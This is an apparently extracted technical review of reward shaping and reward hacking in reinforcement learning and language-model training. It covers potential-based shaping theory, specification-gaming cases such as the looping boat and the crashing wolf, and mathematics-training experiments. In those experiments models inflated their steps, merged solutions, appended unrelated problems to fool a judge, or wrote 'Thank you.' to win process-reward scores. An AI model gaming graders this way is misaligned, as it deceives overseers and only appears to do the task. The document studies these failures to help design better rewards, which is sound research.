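Agent tasks stop, and then the last potential in the sum does not shrink to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an attempt of N steps has a shaped return of

(original return) + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions determine where the attempt ends, so the discounted potential of the final state can change which policy is best. In one example, the agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with potential 0, shaping makes their returns 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, where γ is the discount factor. The state with no reward then has the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

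Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an attempt ends in. He had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward for the final transition, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state. With a zero final potential, the shaping reward on the last step cancels whatever potential the agent has gained or lost along the way.

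The rule applies however an attempt ends, including when the agent reaches a step limit, fills its context window or decides to give up. The same state can therefore have its ordinary potential in an attempt that continues and a potential of zero in one that stops there. Designers can easily get this wrong, because a potential that measures progress is naturally highest at the end of a good attempt, and resetting it to zero seems to punish the agent for finishing.

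### Changing potentials and arbitrary advice

The original theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed, but many designers use a learned model as the potential and keep training it. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the proof to potentials that change over time. The added reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached each state. The sum still telescopes because the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving there. The potential need not converge, and the paper's demonstration included random potentials that never did.

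However, the cancellation can fail in systems that store old transitions for reuse, as Bahrpeyma describes. If the code recomputes the arrival potential with a newer model but keeps the old departure potential, the two no longer match. Recomputing both with the same model restores the fixed-potential form for as long as that model stays in use.

People often have advice about actions ("move right or down") but no potential that expresses it. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any advice into a potential automatically. Their method learns a second value function from the negative of the advice reward and uses its current estimates as a changing potential over states and actions. Once the estimates settle, the shaping reward equals the advice reward on average. They argued that the optimal policy would stay the same if all the estimates started at zero.

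Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in this argument. Shaping shifts the value of an action by its current potential, but the earlier proof used its initial potential. Because the current potential differs between actions, the shift can change which action looks best. They tested the method on a two-by-two grid with advice that pointed away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration.

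The two aims of the conversion conflict. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, an agent that maximizes the shaped reward is maximizing the task reward plus the advice, so bad advice can change which policy is optimal. Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method by adding the current potential back when the agent chooses an action. The agent then found the optimal policy even with bad advice, but good advice now slowed it down. Their alternative does not change the reward. It lets the advice influence the choice of action early in training and reduces that influence to zero before training ends.

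### The three terms of the composite reward

The success bonus rewards the true goal, so only the average step score and the length penalty need a guarantee. The guarantee needed is that policies that maximize the success bonus remain optimal when those two terms are added.

The mean step score does not meet the theorems' condition, first because the step scores are rarely changes in a function of the state. If they were, the scores around any loop back to the same state would add up to zero when γ = 1. Under the rubric of Wan and colleagues, an agent that takes a wrong action with consequences and then fully undoes it returns the application to its earlier condition, but its scores add up to −0.10. No potential that depends only on the application's condition could produce those scores.

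Averaging would break the guarantee even if every score were a change in potential. The scores would then sum to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and their mean would be

(Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀))/N

With the final potential set to zero, this term is −Φ(s₀)/N. If the starting potential is positive, the agent loses less by taking more steps, and if it is negative, the agent gains more by taking fewer. The effect disappears only when the starting potential is zero, which makes the whole term zero. Dividing by N, which the previous sections described as a defence against padding, therefore gives the agent an incentive to lengthen or shorten its episodes that a plain sum of the same scores would not.

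The length penalty comes closer to the required form. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, a constant deduction of λ per step is harmless, because the constant potential Φ = λ/(1 − γ) produces exactly that:

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = −λ

With γ = 1, a penalty of λ per step corresponds to the potential −λt, where t is the number of steps taken so far, because −λ(t + 1) + λt = −λ. An attempt of N steps then ends with a potential of −λN, but Grześ's condition requires zero. Meeting that condition would mean adding λN back on the last step, which would cancel the whole penalty. Without that correction, the penalty can change the ranking of any policies that differ in average length. It is neutral only if every attempt takes the same number of steps.

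A large success bonus doesn't restore the guarantee either. The ranking condition in the previous section ensures that every success scores higher than every failure, but training maximizes an average over attempts. Suppose w = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and the limit is 30 steps. The condition then requires B to exceed 0.79, and B = 1 meets it. One policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 20 steps, and another succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8. If their mean step scores are equal, the first earns 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 from the other two terms and the second earns 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77. B would have to exceed 2.4 for the first policy to score higher. If the success rates were closer, B would have to be larger still, and no finite B is enough for every case.

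| Term | Is it potential-based? | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success bonus | Not shaping; it is the goal | Defines it |
| Sum of changes in potential, ending at zero | Yes | None |
| Mean step score | No, even if each score is a change in potential | Can change it |
| Constant step penalty, endless task with γ < 1 | Yes | None |
| Constant step penalty, task that ends | No, because the final potential is −λN | Can change it unless all attempts have equal length |

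### Why potential-based shaping vanishes under GRPO

Replacing the step scores with a proper potential, as these results suggest, has no effect in training that uses one number per attempt. When γ = 1 and the final potential is zero, Grześ's formula reduces to the original return minus Φ(s₀). All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same task, so Φ(s₀) is the same for each and cancels in group normalization, leaving every advantage as it would be without shaping.

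In the spreadsheet task, for example, suppose the potential starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 when the agent opens the file, again when it opens the export dialog, and again when it picks the Reports folder. It returns to 0 when the attempt ends.

| Attempt | Shaping reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Saved to Reports | +0.25, 0, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | 0 |
| Saved to wrong folder | +0.25, +0.25, 0, −0.50 | 0 |

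The near miss gets no net credit for its two good steps, because the final step cancels the reward they earned. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are still identical and the agent still learns nothing. Potential-based shaping therefore can't solve the problem that led designers to add step scores.

Without the final deduction, the two attempts would receive different scores, 0.75 and 0.50, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Similarly, the progress measure of Hu and colleagues is, in the theorem's terms, a nonzero final potential.

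When each trajectory receives a single reward number, a step-score term can thus have an effect only by adding different amounts to different attempts at the same task. This changes which trajectories earn more reward, or by how much. When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the difference matters even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a success is worth 1 and both a near miss and an aimless failure are worth 0. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails aimlessly is better than one that always nearly succeeds. If a near miss were worth 0.6, a success would still score highest, but the policy that never succeeds would average 0.6 and the other only 0.5.

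Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that add up over transitions. A change to the reward preserves all preferences between gambles over trajectories only if it is some combination of potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, multiplication of the whole reward by a positive number, and changes to transitions that can never occur.

That may be what a designer wants. If an agent has never succeeded, its designer has good reason to prefer an attempt that opened the right dialog over one that wandered about. But the policy-invariance theorem can't justify that preference. It is justified only if there is evidence that the preferred attempts lead to more successes later, or if the user cares about the steps themselves.

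Potentials can make updates less noisy when the algorithm credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. For an action taken in state s, the shaping rewards from that point on add up to −Φ(s), so the credit is the final outcome minus Φ(s). If Φ is the chance of success from each state, a failure counts as −0.8 from a state with a chance of 0.8, and as −0.05 from a state with a chance of 0.05. The subtraction favours no action on average, because s was already settled when the agent chose its action. An agent that never succeeds still gets no reliable information about which action was better.

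### What the theorems leave open

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still slow learning. Zou and colleagues show that the ideal potential is the expected return from each state under the best policy. Shaping with it gives the best action an expected immediate reward of zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent can spot a mistake without waiting for the end of the episode. However, finding this function would nearly solve the task, so practical potentials are approximations. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the potential-based terms were less sensitive to their scale.

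Bahrpeyma describes a result by Eric Wiewiora that helps explain how a potential can speed up learning. For agents that keep a table of estimated action values, a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero, if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values. The potential acts as a first guess that experience later overrides. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this equivalence does not hold for potentials that change during training. GRPO keeps no table of values, so it has no initial values for a potential to improve.

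The theorem also guarantees little about exploration. Reaching the goal remains optimal, but this hardly helps an agent that never reaches it. Some algorithms that explore by assuming unknown states are valuable do have guarantees. Grześ cites a result by John Asmuth and colleagues that shaping preserves this optimism if a state's potential is never below its true optimal value. In harder settings, methods designed to protect the optimum can even hinder learning, as Forbes and colleagues found with several of them in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

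Real training also stops well short of the optimum, so the ranking of mediocre policies matters. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent for this reason. Potential-based shaping preserves it when all attempts share a starting state and end at zero potential, since it then adds the same constant to every policy's expected return. The looser, environment-dependent condition preserves only which policies are best. In the example with two buttons, the bonus of 0.5 kept the better button ahead but halved the difference in reward, which gives the agent less incentive to stop pressing the wrong one.

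Finally, the guarantee applies to the reward the judge gives. If the judge accepts a false announcement that the file is in place, making that announcement may be an optimal policy before shaping, and if so it remains optimal afterwards. Errors in the potential are less dangerous, because the theorem allows any function of the state, including a bad model's rating of it. But the training code must use the same rating when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. If a model rates a state 0.6 on arrival and 0.5 on departure, each visit adds 0.1 to the reward, and an agent could learn to keep coming back. Storing the arrival rating and reusing it on departure prevents this.

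## Evidence from games, simulators and robots

The algebra shows which behaviour would raise a reward, and the theorems show which added terms leave the best policy unchanged. Neither shows whether a real agent will find an exploit, or how much one of those terms will slow its learning. Games and simulators can help answer both questions because researchers can easily repeat a training run with one thing changed. However, the best-known evidence from them consists of anecdotes about single training runs in which the agent did something absurd.

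### The bicycle, the ball and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The second task was hard because the program had to stay upright while it found the way. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles near its starting point.

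Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre the bicycle moves towards a goal 500 metres away, with no penalty for moving away from it. Riding straight there earns 500 and ends the attempt. Riding in a circle 50 metres across earns about 50 per lap, because the bicycle gets about 50 metres closer on one half of the lap and moves back on the other. Without discounting, ten laps earn about as much as the direct ride, and the bicycle can keep circling to earn more.

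In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based, and showed how to build potentials from distances or subgoals. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a complete lap earns no net shaping reward, ignoring discounting. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) described an agent that rides slaloms, lane changes and full circles on request.

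Ng and colleagues also describe a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. A potential that is high when the robot has the ball and low when it doesn't would remove the gain from repeated touches.

OpenAI included CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. However, OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. An agent trained on the game found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

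The boat's agent trained on the game's own score, which had no separate reward for finishing, so B was zero in the composite reward. DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as a case of shaping that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, but that description fits the bicycle better. A designer can delete a faulty shaping term or turn it into a potential-based one. Deleting the points for targets would have left the boat's agent with no reward at all, so the designer needed to add a reward for finishing.

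Averaging the step scores would not have fixed the behavior of either the robot or the boat. If touching the ball scores 1 and any other step scores 0, a robot that touches the ball at every step has a mean of 1, the highest possible. If the success bonus were larger than the whole range of the step term, any attempt that scored a goal would earn more than any amount of vibrating, but the robot would have to score a goal occasionally to learn this.

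### The wolf that ran into a boulder

A wolf-and-sheep game that went viral in China comes closest to the composite reward, because it combines a success bonus with a time penalty. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing about AI, the wolf got +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a boulder and −0.1 for each second without a catch. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to end the attempt by running into a boulder.

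ChinAI gives no time limit for an attempt, but if a chase takes 20 seconds whether or not it succeeds, it is worth 10p − 2 on average, where p is the chance of a catch. An immediate crash is worth −1, so chasing is better only if p is above 10%. For a chase of T seconds, the threshold is 0.01T − 0.1, so a 10-second chase is worthwhile at any chance of success and a 60-second chase only above 50%.

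The threshold also depends on how long it takes to crash. If the nearest boulder is three seconds away, the agent loses 1.3 by crashing, and the threshold for a 20-second chase falls to 7%.

The quitting condition from the arithmetic section applies here, with the boulder penalty added. If the wolf could end the attempt for free, it would need a 20% chance of a catch to justify the chase. The boulder penalty of 1 lowers that to 10%. Raising the penalty to 2 would make an immediate crash no better than a failed 20-second chase, so the wolf would lose nothing by trying.

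One of the designers, known as Sdust, blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep when the team trained it for longer. This fits the arithmetic, because p depends on the wolf's skill. A beginner that catches a sheep in 2% of chases averages −1.8 per chase and does better by crashing, while an expert that succeeds in 80% averages +6. The reward therefore favours chasing only once the wolf is skilled, and discourages the practice it needs to get there. A wolf that always crashed would never improve, so the designers relied on it still chasing sheep occasionally.

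More training would not have fixed the boat's behavior, because its loop scored higher than even a competent race. Before training, designers can calculate the reward for a skilled attempt, a clumsy attempt and the least penalized way to end the attempt. If the skilled attempt doesn't score highest, the reward is wrong. If it does, but the least penalized ending scores higher than the clumsy attempt, the agent may get stuck early in training, and longer training, easier starting tasks or a smaller time penalty could help.

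In all four cases, an ordinary learning algorithm found the exploit without anyone pointing it out. The cases don't show how often this happens, because people rarely write up a reward that worked. ChinAI mentions a Chinese forum thread that collects 28 examples of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, but no such collection counts the runs in which nothing unexpected happened. The cases are also weak evidence about causes. The wolf's designers changed the amount of training, but ChinAI reports no comparison in which they changed only the penalty.

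### Equally safe potentials with very different results

In controlled tests reported in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) compared how quickly an agent learned with different potentials, all of which leave the best policy unchanged.

Their simplest environment is a grid in which the agent walks from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each cell and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They first tested a 25-by-25 grid with the theoretically ideal potential, which is the expected return from each cell under the best policy. The agent learned quickly when the table's values started at 0 or 0.01, but when they started at −1 or 1, it had still not converged after 100,000 steps.

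If every entry in the table starts at the same value Q₀, the first update to an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. If Q₀ is too high, even the best action's estimate falls, and the agent has to try every action repeatedly. If Q₀ is too low, even a mediocre action's estimate rises, and the agent keeps choosing the first such action it tries.

Adding a constant to the potential can correct the mismatch. Lowering every potential by b/(1 − γ) raises each shaping reward by b, except on the last step, where the potential must be zero. The right value of b is (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the ordinary reward for a step. Müller and Kudenko tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with several shifts, training five agents for 250,000 steps in each setting. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, only the agents with the matching shift converged. The others hardly improved,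 even though the underlying potential led directly to the goal.

A further experiment replaced the goal reward with a penalty of 1 for every step, which is a length penalty with no success bonus. Again, only the matching shift led to the best policy, but this time only some runs succeeded. With γ = 0.95 and a table that starts at zero, the shift lowers every potential by 20. Because the potential returns to zero when an attempt ends, the agent collects an extra 20 on the last step.

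The potential was zero at the goal and also wherever the agent was standing when an attempt reached its limit of 250 steps. Some agents got stuck moving in and out of a cell where an earlier attempt had run out of time. The invariance theorem requires the zero potential at the cut-off, and in principle the agents would have recovered with unlimited training. Within the training budget, each run either converged very quickly or not at all.

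The direction of the shift also mattered in two standard control tasks, where a neural network replaced the table and each setting had ten training runs. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. Shifts of zero or below led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while every positive shift left performance near zero. With a shift of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the last step carries an extra reward of 100, so the agent probably learned to drop the pole.

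In Mountain Car, the agent must rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley and loses 1 point for each step. A shift of 1 gave the best results, and the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1. Ending an attempt early is good in Mountain Car but bad in Cart Pole, so the same shift can help in one task and ruin results in the other.

These results show that a constant reward per step can dominate early learning even when it cancels out exactly over the whole attempt. The numbers don't carry over directly to language-model agents trained with GRPO, because GRPO has no initial value estimates.

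### One signal, used as a reward or as a potential

The same two researchers later tested what happens when the step signal comes from an unreliable model. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), a simulated robot arm does jobs such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, picks the image closer to the goal from each pair of camera images. A second model learns from these choices to rate any image.

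One condition used the ratings as a potential, scaled to stay below 0.9 so they could not outweigh the reward of 1 for having the object in place. Another added the learned ratings directly to that reward. This adapts an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which uses such ratings as the whole reward for tasks that have none of their own. Two further groups of agents trained without this combination, one on the success reward alone and the other on a detailed reward written by people. Each condition had five training runs.

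They also measured how reliable the vision-language model was, using 10,000 comparisons per task. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Ratings added to the reward | Ratings used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | Helped | Helped |
| Turn on the burner | 70.2% | Hindered | Helped |
| Flip the light switch | 60.4% | Hindered | Helped |
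| Press the button | 59.4% | Hindered | Helped |
| Open the window | 54.7% | Helped | Helped |

Accuracy did not predict when the direct reward would do harm. The reward hindered the burner task at 70% accuracy and helped with the window at 55%. Its effect probably depends on which images the model gets wrong, since an agent can exploit consistent errors, while random ones only add noise. The models did make consistent errors. In the four tasks that used the model Ovis2, it chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. Two of these tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, are not in the table because Ovis2 was no more accurate than chance. The potential still gave slightly better results in those two tasks than the success reward alone.

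On the button task, the detailed human-written reward led to worse policies than the potential did, even though its terms used exact positions that the vision-language model could only estimate from an image.

Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with correct answers and flipped a chosen share of them at random, to separate the effect of accuracy from other differences between tasks. They ran the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, agents started out worse than those trained with the success reward alone, but they overtook them later, even when every answer was wrong.

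That last result supports the theorem, since a potential that pointed away from the goal only delayed learning. But if a completely wrong potential can beat having none, part of the benefit must come from something other than correct guidance. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping makes the agent explore more, even in a useless direction. Comparing shaping with the success reward alone therefore overstates how much the agent learned from the model's judgment. A potential with random ratings would be a fairer control.

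These tests used SAC, a training algorithm that learns to estimate the value of individual actions. A potential can therefore guide it at each step, whereas the potential cancels out when GRPO gets a single reward per attempt.

### When the success bonus has the wrong size

The arithmetic implies that a success bonus works only if it is large enough relative to the other terms. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an experimental example with a four-fingered robot hand. The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips and must turn an object while holding it clear of the palm, with the palm facing up or down. Each time the object reaches a target angle, the simulator counts a success and sets a new target.

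A language model wrote the reward functions. The method builds on an earlier system, Eureka, in which the model writes several versions of the reward code, a simulator trains a policy with each one, and the model revises the most successful version. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to the model's reward terms, but the scale of those terms varies enormously between versions. A bonus of 1 dominates when the terms add up to 0.1 over an attempt and is negligible when they add up to 100.

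Field and colleagues therefore gave the model the success bonus and a penalty for ending early as variables that its code could multiply by any number. Separately, they changed the prompt to list every variable in the simulation, more than 70, because the models kept writing code with errors. They tested each change alone, both together and neither, with five language models. Each combination produced 100 reward functions. They trained a policy briefly with each function, then trained five new policies at full length with the best of each hundred. The table gives the share of episodes in which the hand achieved more than one success.

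| Language model | Fixed bonus, with or without the variable list | Adjustable bonus and penalty | Adjustable bonus and penalty, plus variable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The best policy trained with a fixed bonus made less than a fifth of a full turn per episode. With both changes, the best policy from each model made 5.1 to 5.5 turns, compared with 4.9 for a reward that human experts had carefully tuned.

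In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 revised the reward after a round of training, raising the multiplier on the success bonus from 25 to 35 and halving the effect of the penalty for ending early. In the next round, the success bonus became the largest term in the reward, averaging 2.0, while the next largest averaged about 0.8.

None of the ten combinations that used the fixed bonus worked, which is strong evidence that it was a problem. The experiment is weaker evidence about why, because the bonus and the penalty became adjustable together and either could be responsible. The new variables also gave the model's code a direct signal of success, which it could build into other terms. For three of the five models, adjustable sizes did not help until the prompt also listed the variables. The safest interpretation is that a badly scaled bonus can prevent learning altogether, but scaling it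 well does not guarantee learning.

Field and colleagues also tested three of the policies trained with model-written rewards on a real hand, after retraining them to rely only on touch and joint positions. In simulation, the policies trained with model-written rewards had turned the object faster than the one trained with the human-designed reward, but failed sooner. Their best runs lasted 23 to 24 seconds on average, compared with 27 for the human-designed reward. On the real hand, the three policies lasted longer than the one trained with the human-designed reward (20.7 to 25.1 seconds, compared with 20.0) and made more turns (1.2 to 1.4, compared with 1.0).

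Choosing a reward by its stability in simulation would have meant picking the one that was least stable on the robot. The suspected cause is the simulator's rigid model of contact, which produces harsher touch signals than the soft sensors on the real fingertips.

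## Experiments that add step scores to language-model training

The robot-arm experiments kept the same unreliable step signal and varied only how the agent used it. Researchers have made similar comparisons with language models, mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. In these experiments, the model's output determines where one step ends and the next begins. In what follows, "iteration" means one round of attempts followed by an update, and "step" always means part of a solution or trajectory.

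### One judge, four rewards

Rahman and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 17,000 problems with 16 solutions each. They first trained it to put every step between tags. Their judge, a model twice as large, works without access to the right answer. It explains what is right or wrong with each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the answer.

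They turned the judge's output into four rewards and compared average accuracy on three tests: MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American math competition.

| Reward | How the step marks enter | Accuracy | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | They don't | 41.13% | Appended problems, until format rules stopped them |
| Mixed | 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × verdict | Lowest of the four | Step inflation |
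| Selective advantage | A step keeps the verdict's advantage only if its mark agrees with it | 44.0% | Step inflation without a step penalty |
| Global step reward | A separate step advantage, with 20% of the weight | 41.19% | One-step solutions without a step penalty |

For comparison, the model scored 38% when trained with a reward that checked its final answer against the correct one, and stayed at its starting level of about 30% when trained with random rewards.

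Selective advantage's three-point lead is uncertain. Each AIME has 30 problems, so solving one more raises the three-test average by 1.1 points. The paper's main results also list the verdict-only model at 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same three tests, an average of 45.1%, which is four points higher than in this comparison.

How the judge reached its verdict made a larger difference. With the verdict-only reward, the result was 34.0% when the judge marked the steps without explaining them and 33.5% when it skipped the steps. Having the judge explain each step therefore added about seven points, even though the reward included no step scores.

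A verdict on a whole solution can also carry information about its steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when several attempts in a group begin with the same text, GRPO in effect credits that opening with their average reward. If three attempts share an opening and two of them succeed, the opening is credited with a success rate of two thirds. They found that such overlaps were common in real training runs. Their proof assumes a loss that weights every token equally. Rahman and colleagues averaged the loss within each solution first, so the proof applies only approximately to their experiment.

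### How 19 steps became 39

Under the mixed reward, the number of steps and the training reward rose together. In one published example, the model has to add up every number base above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It reached the right answer, 70, in 19 steps at iteration 80 and in 39 steps at iteration 270. The earlier solution converts the two numbers to base 10 in two steps, while the later one takes nine, including separate steps to state that 17 and 97 are numbers in base b.

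By the padding formula, extra steps raise the reward only if some step is wrong. The longer solution does contain a wrong step, which lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16. The solution discards 14 two steps later. If the judge marked that step wrong, the error lowered the reward by 0.4/39, or about 0.010, compared with 0.021 in a 19-step solution. The difference is tiny, but when all 16 solutions get the same verdict, group normalization magnifies the remaining differences in reward.

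Rahman and colleagues blame step inflation for the mixed reward's poor accuracy. This is plausible, since training reinforced splitting steps, and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response left padded solutions less room for real work. But they report no run of the mixed reward with a step penalty, so they haven't separated inflation from other possible causes. A small penalty might have been enough to discourage padding. For a 20-step solution with four errors, deducting 0.004 per step would cancel the gain from adding another padding step.

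Selective advantage also led to step inflation, even though it doesn't count steps. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge struggles with long solutions and marks few of their steps wrong, so almost every step keeps its advantage. The rule probably also contributed because it reinforces a trivial but correct step in a solution with a positive advantage, but doesn't penalize that step in a solution with a negative one. A verdict-only reward would have discouraged such steps when solutions failed.

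### Why one long step beat nine short ones

Global step reward produced the opposite behaviour. It gives each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and the model learned to put a whole solution between a single pair of tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a lone step receives the full reward of 1, while each step of a longer solution receives only a fraction of that. The incentive comes from the normalization applied after this division, not from the division alone, since nine steps that earn 1/9 each also total 1.

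Suppose two solutions are entirely correct, one with a single step and the other with nine. The single step gets 1 and each of the nine gets 1/9. The code subtracts the average over all ten steps, 0.2, from each, leaving +0.8 for the single step and −0.09 for each of the nine. A step's advantage is the sum of its own value and those of all later steps, so the first step of the nine-step solution has an advantage of −0.8. (The code also divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.) The step term therefore makes all nine correct steps of the longer solution less likely.

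The judge made merging steps even less risky. It tried to split the single block into several steps, but it typically marked the first part correct, and that mark then applied to the whole solution.

The table's accuracies for selective advantage and global step reward are hard to interpret. The paper says both exploits occur "without step penalties", which implies that the reported runs used penalties, but its formulas include none and it never gives their size or form. The two rewards can't have needed the same penalty, since a deduction for each step would discourage inflation but encourage merging. The mixed reward apparently ran without any correction, so its last place is weak evidence that averaging is worse than the other two methods.

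### Solving a different problem

With the verdict-only reward and no rules about format, the model learned a cruder exploit. One problem was to find how many minutes a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model answered 2.5, when the right answer is 204. It then correctly multiplied a matrix by −½, which was unrelated to the problem, and repeated the multiplication. The judge gave the response a score of 1.0.

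Such appended problems raised the training reward to its maximum within 50 to 100 iterations, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Training with the judge that gave only a verdict worked until about iteration 400 and then failed suddenly. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless the response had exactly one answer tag, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer.

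The reward formula caused step inflation, but this failure happened because the judge graded the wrong problem. The fix was therefore a format rule that a program can check, rather than new weights in the formula.

### Adding up the steps or taking the worst one

*Stop Summation* compares two ways of turning step scores into credit. The usual method gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. The alternative, called PURE, gives the lowest score to the worst step and every step before it, and gives later steps 0. In practice, the code uses a weighted sum in which low scores count most. The scores came from a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on individual steps.

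A nine-step solution from training shows the difference. The first three steps contain only thoughts about the problem, the other six are attempts to solve it, and the answer is wrong.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
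| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Training with the sum makes the thinking more likely and all the solving less likely, including the fourth step, which scored 0.90. A model trained this way learns to think about problems without solving them. Training with the minimum makes no part of the failed solution more likely.

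The minimum is also harder to inflate with padding than the average. The mean score of this wrong solution is 0.28. Five more thinking steps that each scored 0.9 would raise the mean to 0.50 but leave the minimum at −0.70. Merging steps could still raise the minimum if the scorer accepted a long step with an error hidden in it.

An earlier remedy, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, was to sum the differences between neighbouring step scores instead of the scores themselves. Most terms then cancel, so repeating a step no longer adds reward.

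When step scores were summed, training collapsed at iteration 25, even when the reward also included verified answers. By iteration 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% the model scored before training. Using the minimum score instead of the sum kept training stable for much longer. The table shows the best saved version from each run.

| Model | Before training | Verified answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus verified answers for 10% of problems |
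|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The 53.3% average depends heavily on one small test. On AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. Without that test, the combined reward averages 46.0% on this model and the other two about 45.3%. On the other two models, its lead over verified answers alone is about 3.4 points without AMC 2023, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than it looks from the 53.3%. Runs with step scores also learned faster, needing about 30% as many iterations to reach the same MATH-500 accuracy as runs with verified answers alone.

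### The exploits that remained

Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run with step scores alone, the model eventually learned to write nothing, or something like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at iteration 270. The process reward model gave these phrases high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

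One-step solutions also appeared when the baseline for step scores was the average score per step in the group's other responses. Subtracting that baseline at every step penalizes longer solutions, by the same arithmetic as in global step reward. *Stop Summation* avoids this by calculating the baseline per token.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found both exploits again with other scorers. A scorer trained on labelled steps led to empty or nonsensical responses, and one trained without labels led to single-step responses.

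A run that doubled the weight of the step scores failed in another way, even though the reward also included answer verification. At iteration 361, the model first produced some correct but long and very repetitive responses, and training collapsed four iterations later. Counting such responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model then produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed. The answer check didn't penalize these responses because their answers were right, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

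### A five-point gain on 23 tasks

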